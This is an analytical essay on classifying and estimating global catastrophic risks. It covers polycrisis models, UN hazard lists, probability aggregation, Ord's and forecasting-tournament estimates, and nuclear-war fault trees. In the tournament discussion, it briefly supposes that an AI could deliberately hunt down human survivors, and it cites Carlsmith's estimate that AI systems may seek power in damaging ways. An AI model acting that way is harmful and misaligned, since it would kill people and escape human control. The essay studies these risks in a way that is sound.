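The framework still starts with a hazard that has some probability of happening. Arnscheidt and colleagues concede that this approach fits some pathways poorly, especially when hazards develop slowly or trigger one another. Two related models address these cases more directly.

Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Synchronous failure*, describe how several systems can fail together. They think the growing scale of human activity, greater connectivity and the loss of diversity encourage three types of process that can lead to such failures. In a "long fuse big bang", stress builds up for a long time before a system changes suddenly. "Simultaneous stresses" are separate pressures that together do what none could do alone. In a "ramifying cascade", a failure spreads through the links within a system or between systems.

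The three can combine. In the model of Homer-Dixon and colleagues, stresses first tip a single system, such as a region's food supply. If several systems tip at about the same time, they may produce a larger crisis, which then spreads worldwide. The wheat disease might start this way, after decades in which farmers gave up older varieties, and it might do the most damage if it coincided with a fuel shortage.

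Their case studies are the financial, energy and food crises of 2008–2009. Expensive fuel, for example, raises the cost of producing fertiliser, running tractors and transporting grain. These cases are good evidence that crises in different systems can cause or worsen one another. They are much weaker evidence about global catastrophe, because far less than a tenth of humanity died. Other researchers have applied the three process types to the collapse of Late Bronze Age societies, where the damage was far greater but confined to one part of the world.

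Carl Folke, one of the paper's authors, says in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A new landscape of global crises* (2015) that human wellbeing depends on tightly connected energy, food, water, climate and financial systems, and calls for more research on those connections.

Some of the same researchers later developed a model of "polycrisis", a popular term for several crises that make one another worse. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2023), in *Global Polycrisis*, call this "crisis entanglement". As Arnscheidt and colleagues describe the model, a stress is a slow pressure that weakens a system, a trigger pushes the system towards the ridge, and a crisis occurs when it is about to go over. A crisis differs from an outcome because the system might still roll back. Stresses, triggers and crises in one system can affect those in another.

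The table applies three of these vocabularies to the wheat disease.

| Part of the scenario | Liu and colleagues | Arnscheidt and colleagues | Polycrisis model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers gradually abandon older varieties | Active vulnerability | Vulnerability | Stress |
| The disease appears | Hazard | Hazard | Trigger |
| Many countries depend on imported wheat | Exposure | Vulnerability | Stress |
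| Governments ban exports and prices rise | Institutional vulnerability | Amplification | Crisis |
| Survivors no longer know how to farm without machines | Vulnerability | Latent risk | No separate term |

The polycrisis model makes it easier to see that the disease and the loss of older varieties work on different timescales. It is less helpful for the last row. Lawrence and colleagues focus on causal chains that actually do harm, whereas Arnscheidt and colleagues want to keep the idea of risk because the worst outcomes have not happened yet.

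The word "polycrisis" has also met a backlash. In *Earth's Polycrisis Is No Mere Illusion*, Homer-Dixon and two co-authors reply that the idea can motivate urgent research into how global crises interact. This is a reasonable defence of a research programme, though the research could be worthwhile even if most crises turned out to interact only weakly.

### Official lists

Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) brought some of this thinking to the United Nations in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for the UN's disaster office and the International Science Council. They point out that definitions and classifications often centre on outcomes, and argue for more attention to the process by which hazards escalate.

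They started from an official catalogue of 302 hazards and surveyed experts about which could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. Using 254 responses, they selected ten, from four parts of the catalogue:

- Geological: the gas and fine particles from large volcanic eruptions
- Biological: pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, and blooms of toxic or otherwise damaging algae
- Technological: nuclear weapons and the winter they could cause, radioactive materials, breakdowns of infrastructure, and failures of the internet of things (everyday devices that connect to the internet)
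- Social: international armed conflict, and the damage that wars do to the environment

Respondents also named climate change and AI, which were missing from the catalogue. Stauffer and colleagues treat both as processes that can create or amplify other hazards.

The ten were the hazards on which respondents agreed most, not necessarily the most dangerous. All 26 people who gave an opinion on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, while 38 thought flash floods could and 39 thought they could not. A hazard needed only five responses to be included, so one that a few specialists in the subject agreed on could rank above one that divided a much larger group. None of the ten comes from the catalogue's extraterrestrial section, which includes near-Earth objects, although an asteroid impact is the standard example of a global catastrophe.

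Stauffer and colleagues then look for features that the dangerous hazards share, so that governments can prepare for hazards nobody has listed. These features include exponential growth, global reach, and the ability to overwhelm emergency services and damage trust between countries. Not every hazard has every feature. Volcanic gas, for instance, does not multiply exponentially as a pandemic does. The search is still useful because it leads to what they call "circuit-breakers", actions that stop a disaster from growing, regardless of what started it.

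The British government separates acute risks from chronic ones. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response. In 2025 it also published a Chronic Risks Analysis, which covers long-term problems that wear away the country's economy, security or way of life. A chronic risk may lack the triggering event that an acute risk has, or it may be a condition that makes other disasters more likely or more harmful.

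This division between sudden and slow problems is useful in practice because rescue teams and long-term investment need different plans and budgets. But a single pathway can involve both. Antimicrobial resistance builds up over decades, and Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate that resistant bacteria were associated with 4.95 million deaths in 2019. Resistance could also turn a manageable outbreak into an epidemic, so officials preparing for the outbreak would need to know about it too.

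### Can anything be a vulnerability?

A common objection to schemes of this kind is that their categories are too broad. In the survey, about half of the people who judged flash floods thought they could escalate into a global catastrophe, and by that standard it is hard to think of a hazard that could not. Vulnerability is at least as broad, since Liu and colleagues' examples of vulnerabilities and exposures include greeting customs, global diets, distrust of governments, inequality and the growth of cities.

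Opposite designs can both count as vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues include centralised electricity grids because a solar flare could disable them, but Stauffer and colleagues note that decentralised systems may have more local points of failure, which could overwhelm emergency services. The category therefore doesn't help an engineer choose between the two designs.

Supporters can reply that a vulnerability is always a vulnerability to something. Arnscheidt and colleagues build this into their definition, which refers to damage from a given hazard or combination of hazards. We could then estimate how many fewer people would die if farmers grew twice as many varieties of wheat. If the answer was hardly any, the lack of variety would not be an important vulnerability to the disease. This is a good test, but Liu and colleagues do not apply it to their examples. They offer the examples as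 starting points for research, and a long list is fine for that purpose, though a finance ministry would need a much shorter one.

Another weakness is that some parts of vulnerability are hard to measure. The number of months a country could live on its food stores is fairly easy to measure, but trust in public authorities is harder, and the resilience of the whole global system is harder still. Arnscheidt and colleagues say that we face "deep uncertainty", in which people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. They suggest structured methods of collecting expert judgement, but the UN survey shows that the results can depend heavily on who answers and how the researchers count the answers.

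Some decisions do not need precise measurements. Both stored food and alternative foods would help after several kinds of disaster, so a government can have good reason to stockpile food without knowing which disaster is most likely. But the government still has to decide how much to store and what to give up to pay for it.

Finally, researchers rarely show how a vulnerability would lead to extinction. The grounding of the *Ever Given* delayed cargo, the crises of 2008–2009 did not end civilisation, and earlier societies that collapsed left survivors. This is a bigger problem for Liu and colleagues, who write about existential outcomes, than for Arnscheidt and colleagues, who avoid the term "existential risk" and mostly discuss global catastrophe. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would fall within the scope of Arnscheidt and colleagues' work.

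Defenders of Liu and colleagues could answer that lists of hazards often have the same gap, since researchers include nuclear war although nobody has shown that it would kill everyone. This is a fair point about consistency, but it gives us no more reason to expect extinction from a vulnerability. To show that the wheat disease could cause extinction, a researcher would have to explain why people who grew other food also starved, why the survivors could not plant a different crop, and why their numbers kept falling after the famine ended.

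## How each classification affects probability estimates

Researchers can assign a probability to any class in these schemes, but they can add those probabilities only if no possible future belongs to two classes. Outcome classes can meet this condition fairly easily, but classes of cause and process usually overlap, since one disaster may involve a war, a famine and an incompetent government.

### Adding up outcomes

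Suppose someone thinks, to use invented numbers, that there is a 3% chance of extinction this century, a 2% chance of unrecoverable collapse and a 1% chance of unrecoverable dystopia. The world can't end up in two of these states, so these add up to a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe. A few cases need a rule to avoid double counting. For example, if the survivors of a permanent collapse die out after ten thousand years, we could count the result as either collapse or extinction, but not both.

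Thresholds of severity are nested, so we can't add their probabilities. A disaster that kills everyone also meets the threshold of killing 10% of humanity. If the chance of a global catastrophe is 9% and the chance of extinction is 1%, the chance of a global catastrophe that falls short of extinction is 8%.

To work out the chance of an outcome from the various ways it could come about, we can use the law of total probability:

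P(X) = P(X | B<sub>1</sub>) × P(B<sub>1</sub>) + … + P(X | B<sub>n</sub>) × P(B<sub>n</sub>)

Here X is the outcome, each B is one way the century might go, and P(X | B) is the chance of X if B happens. The formula is valid only if the Bs form a partition, meaning exactly one of them happens in every possible future. "War" and "crop failure" do not form a partition, because a century could contain both or neither.

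### Ten collapses and their causes

Suppose there are 100 equally likely histories of the coming century, and 10 end in collapse. Six of those collapses involve a war and five involve a crop failure, including three that involve both. The other two involve neither. War is then involved in 60% of the collapses, crop failure in 50%, and only other causes in 20%. These shares add up to 130% because the three collapses that involve both war and crop failure are counted twice.

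We can remove the overlap by sorting the histories into four groups. The table adds invented figures for the size of each group.

| What the history contains | Histories | Collapses | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| War only | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Crop failure only | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Both | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Neither | 50 | 2 | 4% |

The law of total probability now gives the right answer:

(0.1 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.1) + (0.04 × 0.5) = 0.1

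This method soon becomes unmanageable. Ten causes would produce 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 groups, and nobody has evidence about most of them. Researchers therefore tend to estimate each cause separately and accept some overlap. This causes little error when the causes are rare and unrelated, since two independent risks of 1% give a total of 1.99%, close to their sum of 2%. But two independent risks of 50% give a total of 75%, far below their sum of 100%. The defence-layer formula, p = c × g × e, has the same limitation, because we can add its results for several risks only if we assign each extinction to just one of them.

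We could instead attribute each collapse to whichever cause came first. The shares would then add up to 100%, but only because of this convention. If a war ruined the harvest, we would attribute the collapse entirely to the war, even though larger grain stores might have prevented it.

### How many collapses would prevention stop?

Crop failure is involved in 5 of the 10 collapses, but ending it might prevent fewer than 5, because 3 of them also involve war. If war alone would have caused collapse in 1 of those 3, ending crop failure would prevent 4 collapses: the 2 without a war and 2 of the 3 with one.

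Suppose also that crop failure alone would not have caused any of the shared collapses. Ending war would then prevent all 6 collapses that involve it. Together, the two programmes would prevent 8 collapses rather than 4 + 6 = 10, because either programme alone would prevent the 2 that needed both causes.

Judging each programme separately can also understate what the two would achieve together. If either cause would have been enough in all 3 shared cases, ending crop failure alone would prevent only 2 collapses and ending war alone would prevent only 3, but doing both would still prevent 8. The separate estimates leave out the 3 shared cases because preventing those collapses requires both programmes.

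The share of catastrophes that involve a given cause is therefore a poor guide to what preventing that cause would achieve. To estimate that effect, we need to know what would have happened without the cause, which is harder to determine. Historians argue about this even for past wars.

### A mixed list of 12 risks

In *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) looked for risks whose worst impact was for practical purposes infinite, meaning either the end of all human life or a collapse into great suffering from which civilisation never recovers.

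"12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation" sorts the risks into four categories. The current risks are extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, a global pandemic and global system collapse. The "exogenic" risks, whose basic probability people can't control, are a major asteroid impact and a super-volcano. The emerging risks are synthetic biology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and unknown consequences. The fourth category contains only future bad global governance.

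A single sequence of events could count towards three of the 12 risks: asteroid impact, global system collapse and bad governance. For example, governments might ignore astronomers' warnings, an asteroid might then ruin the world's harvests, and the economy might collapse and never recover. The asteroid impact is a triggering event, while global system collapse is a worldwide economic or social breakdown, which an impact could cause. Bad governance covers failures to solve problems such as extreme poverty, as well as the construction of a global totalitarian state, which Ord would call an outcome if it were permanent.

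Pamlin and Armstrong tried to limit the overlap. They left out population growth, for example, because it does its damage mainly through other risks on the list. But participants at two workshops, one with risk experts in Oxford and one with financial experts in London, agreed to add global system collapse. One reason to include it is that a tightly connected economy might fail from internal causes, without any of the other 11 risks occurring. However, the entry also covers collapses that begin with an outside shock, so it can overlap with those risks.

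The list is useful as a research agenda, and Pamlin and Armstrong compare the risks to dominoes because one can set off another. Its probabilities are less suitable for adding up, because Pamlin and Armstrong describe them as placeholder estimates, give no figure for some entries, and use a period of 200 years for climate change and 100 years for the others.

### Ord's table by cause

Ord defines existential catastrophe by outcome, but in *The Precipice* he estimates its probability by cause. For the hundred years after 2020, he gave unaligned AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing one, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage 1 in 1,000 each. He gave naturally arising pandemics 1 in 10,000, and asteroids, eruptions and other natural events a combined 1 in 10,000. For the remaining human-made risks, he gave 1 in 30 to unforeseen ones and 1 in 50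 to others. He estimated the total risk at 1 in 6.

The rows add up to about 19%, while Ord's overall estimate of 1 in 6 is about 17%. If the risks were independent, the total would be just under 18%. These differences are too small to matter, because Ord rounds his figures heavily and says the true values could easily be three times higher or lower. The numbers are one philosopher's judgement in 2020, and nobody could have calculated most of them from past frequencies.

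Since the table has no column for the outcome, readers cannot tell how much of the 1 in 6 is extinction and how much is collapse or dystopia. Many have assumed that it is all extinction. *Democratising Risk* complains that the media repeatedly make this mistake, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* makes it too, calling Ord's figure a "16% total chance of extinction".

### Risk factors

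Ord's table leaves out conditions that make other catastrophes more likely, such as tension between the great powers. He calls these risk factors and measures them separately. Let X be an existential catastrophe and F a quantity that might affect its probability. The contribution of F is

P(X | F = f<sub>sq</sub>) − P(X | F = f<sub>min</sub>)

where f<sub>sq</sub> is the level of F if things go on as they are (the status quo) and f<sub>min</sub> is the lowest level that people could achieve. F is a risk factor if the result is greater than zero. The formula measures how far the total risk would fall if people reduced F as much as possible.

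Ord guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to go to war with one another. Given his total of 1 in 6, that is about 1.7 percentage points, much more than the 0.1% he assigns to nuclear war. Most of the difference would have to come from other risks he lists. Countries at war might, for instance, develop dangerous weapons or rush to build AI before they knew how to control it.

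We can't add great-power war to the table as another row, because its 1.7 points are already part of the figures for AI, pandemics and so on, and the new total would count them twice. We also can't add the contributions of several risk factors together, for the same reason that we couldn't add the collapses prevented by ending war to those prevented by ending crop failure.

We must also treat the conditional probabilities as estimates of what would happen if people changed F. If we merely learned that tension was low, we might infer that governments were unusually competent, and competence could reduce the risk in other ways. Greaves's distinction between what an event causes and what we can infer from it applies here too.

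*Democratising Risk* rejects the distinction between direct risks and risk factors, arguing that nobody understands societies or the Earth system well enough to draw it. On this view, we should ask how much something raises the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world, instead of whether it "is an existential risk". Climate change is the most disputed case. The criticism is fair when applied to a list divided into "risks" and "risk factors", but it is much weaker against Ord's formula, which addresses nearly the same question the critics propose. We could apply the formula to an asteroid impact as easily as to distrust between governments, but it doesn't provide the evidence needed to estimate its two probabilities.

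### A tournament that separated cause from severity

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, estimated risks by both cause and severity. About half of its 169 participants were experts and half were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They made forecasts individually, worked in teams to explain and revise them, and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning.

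Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Under this method, participants also predict one another's forecasts and score higher the closer they come. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that under the right rules each person's best strategy is to think hard about the question and answer honestly. They accepted that the method measures agreement between people and does not check forecasts against an objective truth.

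In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the superforecasters' median forecasts, taken from an EA Forum post, alongside Ord's estimates. The fourth column is the probability of extinction divided by the probability of catastrophe.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
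|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Natural events such as asteroid impacts | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 11% | 16.7% |

The ranking of the risks depends on the outcome. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call an agency risk. A list that covered only one outcome would not show this reversal. The shares in the fourth column are rough, because dividing one group median by another doesn't give the typical person's view of how likely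 a catastrophe is to end in extinction.

Ord's figures are not directly comparable with the tournament's, because his cover a longer period and include permanent collapse and dystopia. These differences could explain some of the gap between 10% and 0.38% for AI. Including collapse and dystopia would alone explain the whole gap only if Ord thought AI was about 25 times as likely to cause them as to cause extinction.

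### When the parts do not match the total

The five causes in the table add up to 7.98% for catastrophe and 0.47% for extinction. When participants forecast the totals in separate questions, the medians were 9.05% and 1%. The five causes therefore seem to leave out more than half of the extinction risk.

Some of the difference may come from dangers that the table omits, or from several disasters combined. But the medians for each cause need not add up to the median total, even when every forecaster's estimates are consistent. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe and every other cause 0%, a second does the same for nuclear weapons, and a third for pathogens. The median total is then 9%, but the median for each cause is 0%.

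The tournament probably contained less disagreement of this kind. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks. This suggests that people's estimates for particular causes partly reflect how dangerous they think the world is in general, in which case five forecasts from the same person are not five independent pieces of evidence.

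Another complication is that participants did not debate the biological figures in teams. The funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens might spread dangerous information, so the organisers left that topic out of the main tournament and asked about both engineered and natural pathogens in a survey afterwards.

### Experts, superforecasters and later results

The experts were more worried, with the median expert giving a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. AI specialists gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI. Four months of discussion and prizes for persuasion changed few minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking to support what they already believed. They found that the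 people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future.

The experts were not a random sample of their professions either. According to figures quoted in comments on the announcement, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

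Participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction from AI was 0.088%. This might mean that better forecasters were less worried, but superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. According to the EA Forum post, they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

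A survey after the tournament asked for the probability of human extinction assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI that could fully and cheaply replace human labour, or transform the world as deeply) arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, while their earlier median for extinction from AI was 0.225%. If AI could cause extinction only in futures where artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, and caused all the extinctions in those futures, the law of total probability would imply a probability of 0.225 / 1, or about 23%, that it arrives by then. This is another calculation with medians, but it shows how two people could agree about the danger of advanced AI and still give very different totals because they disagree about when it will arrive.

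By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The clearest errors in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concern AI. AI achieved a gold-medal result in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by then, and experts 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and removing carbon dioxide from the air.

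However, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The results therefore give little reason to trust either group's figures for 2100 over the other's. They do give good reason to treat the AI forecasts as dated. Participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and Ord's estimates are two years older.

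### How dividing up a problem changes the answer

Even a list without overlaps can distort estimates, because the way a researcher divides a problem affects how people think about it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The tree sorted possible causes into branches, such as the battery or the fuel system, and participants estimated how often each branch would be responsible.

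Some participants received a tree with several branches missing. They should have counted the missing problems under "all other problems", but they hardly did so. In one comparison, that branch's share should have risen about sixfold but only roughly doubled.

*Fault Trees* also found that when one branch was split into two, people gave the two parts together more importance than they had given the whole. Adding detail to the whole tree or to just some of its branches had only a small effect, so the number of separate branches seems to matter more than the amount of detail.

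Later psychologists called this kind of division "unpacking". In a 1994 study by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, people estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. Others estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and any other natural cause separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%. To explain the difference, Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a more detailed description brings more possibilities to mind.

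Experts show the effect too. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues reported in 1995 that doctors who read about a patient with abdominal pain and saw a short list of diagnoses gave "none of the above" a 50% probability. Doctors who saw a longer list gave the added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. But Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking a category could lower its estimated probability if the examples mentioned were untypical, perhaps because people then thought less about the common ones.

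These experiments dealt with car faults and illnesses, so we can't use them to calculate a correction for estimates of extinction, but they do suggest checking how risks are divided. The tournament's figure of 1.8% for a biological catastrophe is the sum of separate medians for natural and engineered pathogens, and people asked a single question about pandemics might have given a lower number. A list with both "global pandemic" and "synthetic biology" but only one entry for nuclear war may draw extra attention to disease for the same reason.

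Missing causes are harder to deal with. Ord at least gives unforeseen dangers a substantial probability, 1 in 30, the same as engineered pandemics. The experiments suggest that most of us would set this probability too low, but they don't show whether 1 in 30 is high enough. The tournament's separate question about total risk is a useful check, because a large gap between the total and the parts can prompt researchers to look for missing causes.

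The answer format also affects estimates. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement cites a survey in which members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it would be weaker among tournament participants. The two versions may also have given people different comparison examples, so the format might not explain the whole difference.

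Pathway models have a different problem. They multiply the probabilities of successive steps, so modest changes to each step can change the result a lot. The EA Forum post cites an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for one pathway to AI systems seeking power in unintended and highly damaging ways by 2070. He gave its four steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, each assuming the earlier steps had happened, and the product is about 14%. Raising every step by 10 percentage points would give 25%, and lowering every step by 10 points would give 6%.

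A researcher can therefore unintentionally lower the estimate by adding steps and treating each as uncertain when some would follow almost automatically from earlier ones. Leaving out other routes to the same outcome also makes the estimate too low. Listing many routes separately can make it too high, because people may overestimate each one and because the routes may overlap.

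## Nuclear war under each classification

"Nuclear war" names a triggering event. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) defines it as an attack by one state on another with nuclear weapons. This covers a war with one warhead as well as one with thousands. The only nuclear war so far, in 1945, destroyed two Japanese cities and led to none of Ord's three outcomes. A war today could be far larger. *Extinction of the human species* puts the world's stockpile at about 12,500 warheads, nearly nine-tenths of them American or Russian.

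The label also doesn't specify how the war began. A faulty computer, a deliberate attack or a terrorist's bomb could each start one. Nuclear war therefore belongs to several classes in both process and outcome schemes, and we can classify a particular war only after specifying the rest of its pathway.

### A false alarm and an escalating war

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe two such pathways. In the false-alarm scenario, an early-warning system malfunctions and a nuclear power, wrongly believing it is about to be destroyed, launches a first strike. The war causes a nuclear winter, and humanity dies out. This is an accident that scales up by leverage, and its final stage is a habitat risk.

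In the escalation scenario, one side in a conventional war deliberately uses nuclear weapons. Either no nuclear winter follows or some people survive it. But civilisation never recovers, and the survivors' descendants eventually die in a disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided. The scenario starts as a conflict risk, scales up by leverage, and ends as a capability risk.

Under Ord's scheme, the false-alarm scenario would count as extinction and the escalation scenario as unrecoverable collapse, at least until the last survivors died. The table shows how several measures would affect each scenario.

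| Measure | False alarm, then nuclear winter | Escalating war, then collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Give leaders more time to check an alarm | Helps | Does little, because the attack is deliberate |
| Keep nuclear and conventional forces apart | Does little about a faulty sensor | Helps |
| Settle the dispute before fighting starts | Helps if the alarm would have come during a crisis | Helps |
| Prepare foods that need little sunlight | Helps | Helps only if there is a nuclear winter |
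| Preserve tools and technical knowledge | Helps only if people can eat | Helps |
| Block a launch order at a leverage point | Helps | Helps |

The second row covers what specialists call entanglement. The Carnegie Endowment (2018), a research institute, gives the example of American and Russian ports that host submarines both with and without nuclear weapons. China, Russia and the United States appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on entangled targets if a conventional war breaks out. A navy trying to sink the submarines without nuclear weapons might therefore threaten part of its enemy's nuclear force, and the enemy might use its remaining nuclear weapons before it lost them too.

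Food measures alone might not prevent a lasting collapse. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* considers how New Zealand could feed itself if all its trade stopped. A country that succeeded would avoid starvation but might still be unable to make medicines or replace its machinery. This problem does not arise in the false-alarm scenario, because nobody survives.

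### A fault tree for inadvertent war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how often the United States or Russia might launch missiles because of a false alarm. Its fault tree traces a launch back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

The tree follows the American warning procedure. When a sensor picks up a possible missile, operators hold a conference to investigate. If another type of sensor confirms the signal, they hold a second conference to assess the threat. If they have high confidence in the threat, they call a third, at which the president must decide whether to launch. This gives

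rate of inadvertent war = A × p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × p<sub>3</sub>

where A is the number of false alarms a year, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the chances that an alarm reaches the second and third conferences, and p<sub>3</sub> is the chance that the leader then launches. Barrett and colleagues apply this reasoning separately to calm periods and crises, and to ordinary false alarms and nuclear terrorist attacks that look like an attack by the other country. They then add the results.

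Crises make the procedure more dangerous. Barrett and colleagues assume that both satellites and radar must detect an attack in calm periods, but that either is enough in a crisis. An alarm that operators cannot explain in time may also count as evidence of an attack. The time available ranges from about half an hour for a missile launched from another continent to almost none for one launched from a submarine close to the coast.

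The inputs come from a small amount of evidence:

| Input | Values in the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms that reach the first conference | 43 to 255 a year | American records from 1977 to 1983 |
| False alarms that reach the second | None or two a year | The same records |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0% to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three possible cases in 50 years |
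| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 |

Barrett and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of values from ranges like these. The median probability of an inadvertent war was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%. Assuming that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm periods lowered the median to 0.3% and the mean to 1%.

In the model, about half of the average risk comes from crises, although the two countries would spend only about 14 hours a year in one, given the average chance and length of a crisis. An hour of crisis is hundreds of times as dangerous as an hour of calm. The risk of accidental war therefore depends heavily on political conflicts, which a classification by origin puts in a different class from accidents.

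The least certain input is the chance that a leader would launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, which occurred in 1995 when Russia detected a Norwegian scientific rocket. For events that have never happened, they start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the cases in which the event did not occur. After *n* such cases, the average estimate is 1 / (n + 2). With one case, the estimate is 1 in 3, which mostly reflects the starting assumption. They acknowledge that their method is better at producing a range than a best estimate.

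If false alarms were rarer than the old records indicate, the same method would give a lower estimate of the risk. The estimate would fall proportionally less than the false alarm rate, because fewer harmless alarms would mean less evidence that the later stages of the procedure catch them.

The absence of a war is only a weak check on the results. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war would be enough to reject, with 95% confidence, an average estimate above about 8% a year. Their mean of 2% is below that threshold, but a mean of 0.02% would be too. They also assume that Russian procedures resemble American ones and that the false alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 still apply. The command that runs the American system stopped releasing its figures in the mid-1980s.

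The model is more useful for comparing measures, because an error in the overall rate matters less to the comparison. The table gives the median annual probability of an inadvertent war under each measure.

| Measure | If leaders might launch at any time | If they would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country keeps its missile submarines far from the other's coast | 0.5% | 0.1% |
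| Both countries do so | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert level half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries do so | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Moving the submarines gives each side more time to determine whether an alarm is real, which matters most in a crisis. But each country would have to believe that the other had moved them, and one might exploit the other's belief to launch a surprise attack. Lowering alert levels is safest if the other side cannot tell when it happens. A measure that prevents accidents could therefore make a deliberate war more likely. Barrett and colleagues want further analysis of such effects before anyone recommends either measure.

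### Fourteen routes and sixty incidents

Baum and colleagues extend this approach to all nuclear-armed states and all the routes to war they could identify. They distinguish states that intend to strike first from states that strike first because they believe they are retaliating:

λ = λ<sub>T</sub> × P<sub>T</sub> + λ<sub>F</sub> × P<sub>F</sub>

Here λ is the number of nuclear wars expected per year. λ<sub>T</sub> is the yearly rate of threats that could provoke an intentional first strike, and P<sub>T</sub> is the chance that such a threat provokes one. λ<sub>F</sub> and P<sub>F</sub> are the corresponding figures for false beliefs that a nuclear attack has begun.

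Six of the 14 routes involve an intentional first strike. They begin with a crisis, a conventional war in which at least one main belligerent has nuclear weapons, or one in which nuclear-armed states only support countries that have none. Each of these can escalate deliberately or by accident. The other eight routes involve a mistake. Four start with a real nuclear explosion that is not an act of war: an unauthorised explosion, the explosion of a bomb built by terrorists, an accident at home or an accident abroad. The remaining four start with false alarms caused by military exercises, harmless events such as rocket launches, human error or faulty equipment.

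This breakdown is much finer than the single class of "accident", which matters for prevention. Better training could reduce human error and better purchasing decisions could reduce equipment faults, but neither would stop an army from holding a provocative exercise when tensions are high. NATO's 1983 Able Archer exercise alarmed the Soviet Union because it looked like preparation for a real nuclear attack.

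Baum and colleagues do not estimate any of the probabilities, because doing so would require too much guesswork. One nuclear war in 72 years suggests a rate of 1 in 72 per year, but they distrust that figure for several reasons. In 1945 only one country had nuclear weapons, so it had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation. Conditions also change from year to year. Finally, a large enough war since then might have left nobody alive to estimate the rate.

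"A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War" lists 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, including World War II, which did. These incidents are better evidence of how often a pathway to nuclear war begins than of how often it ends in one. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, American forces dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the commanding officer ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to permit the launch, but in others the submarine never came close to firing.

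Researchers disagree in the same way about the record as a whole. Some think many incidents nearly caused a nuclear war, while others think none has come close to causing one since 1945. The dataset is also probably more complete for American incidents and conventional wars than for nuclear terrorism, so we can't estimate the relative danger of the 14 routes by counting the entries under each.

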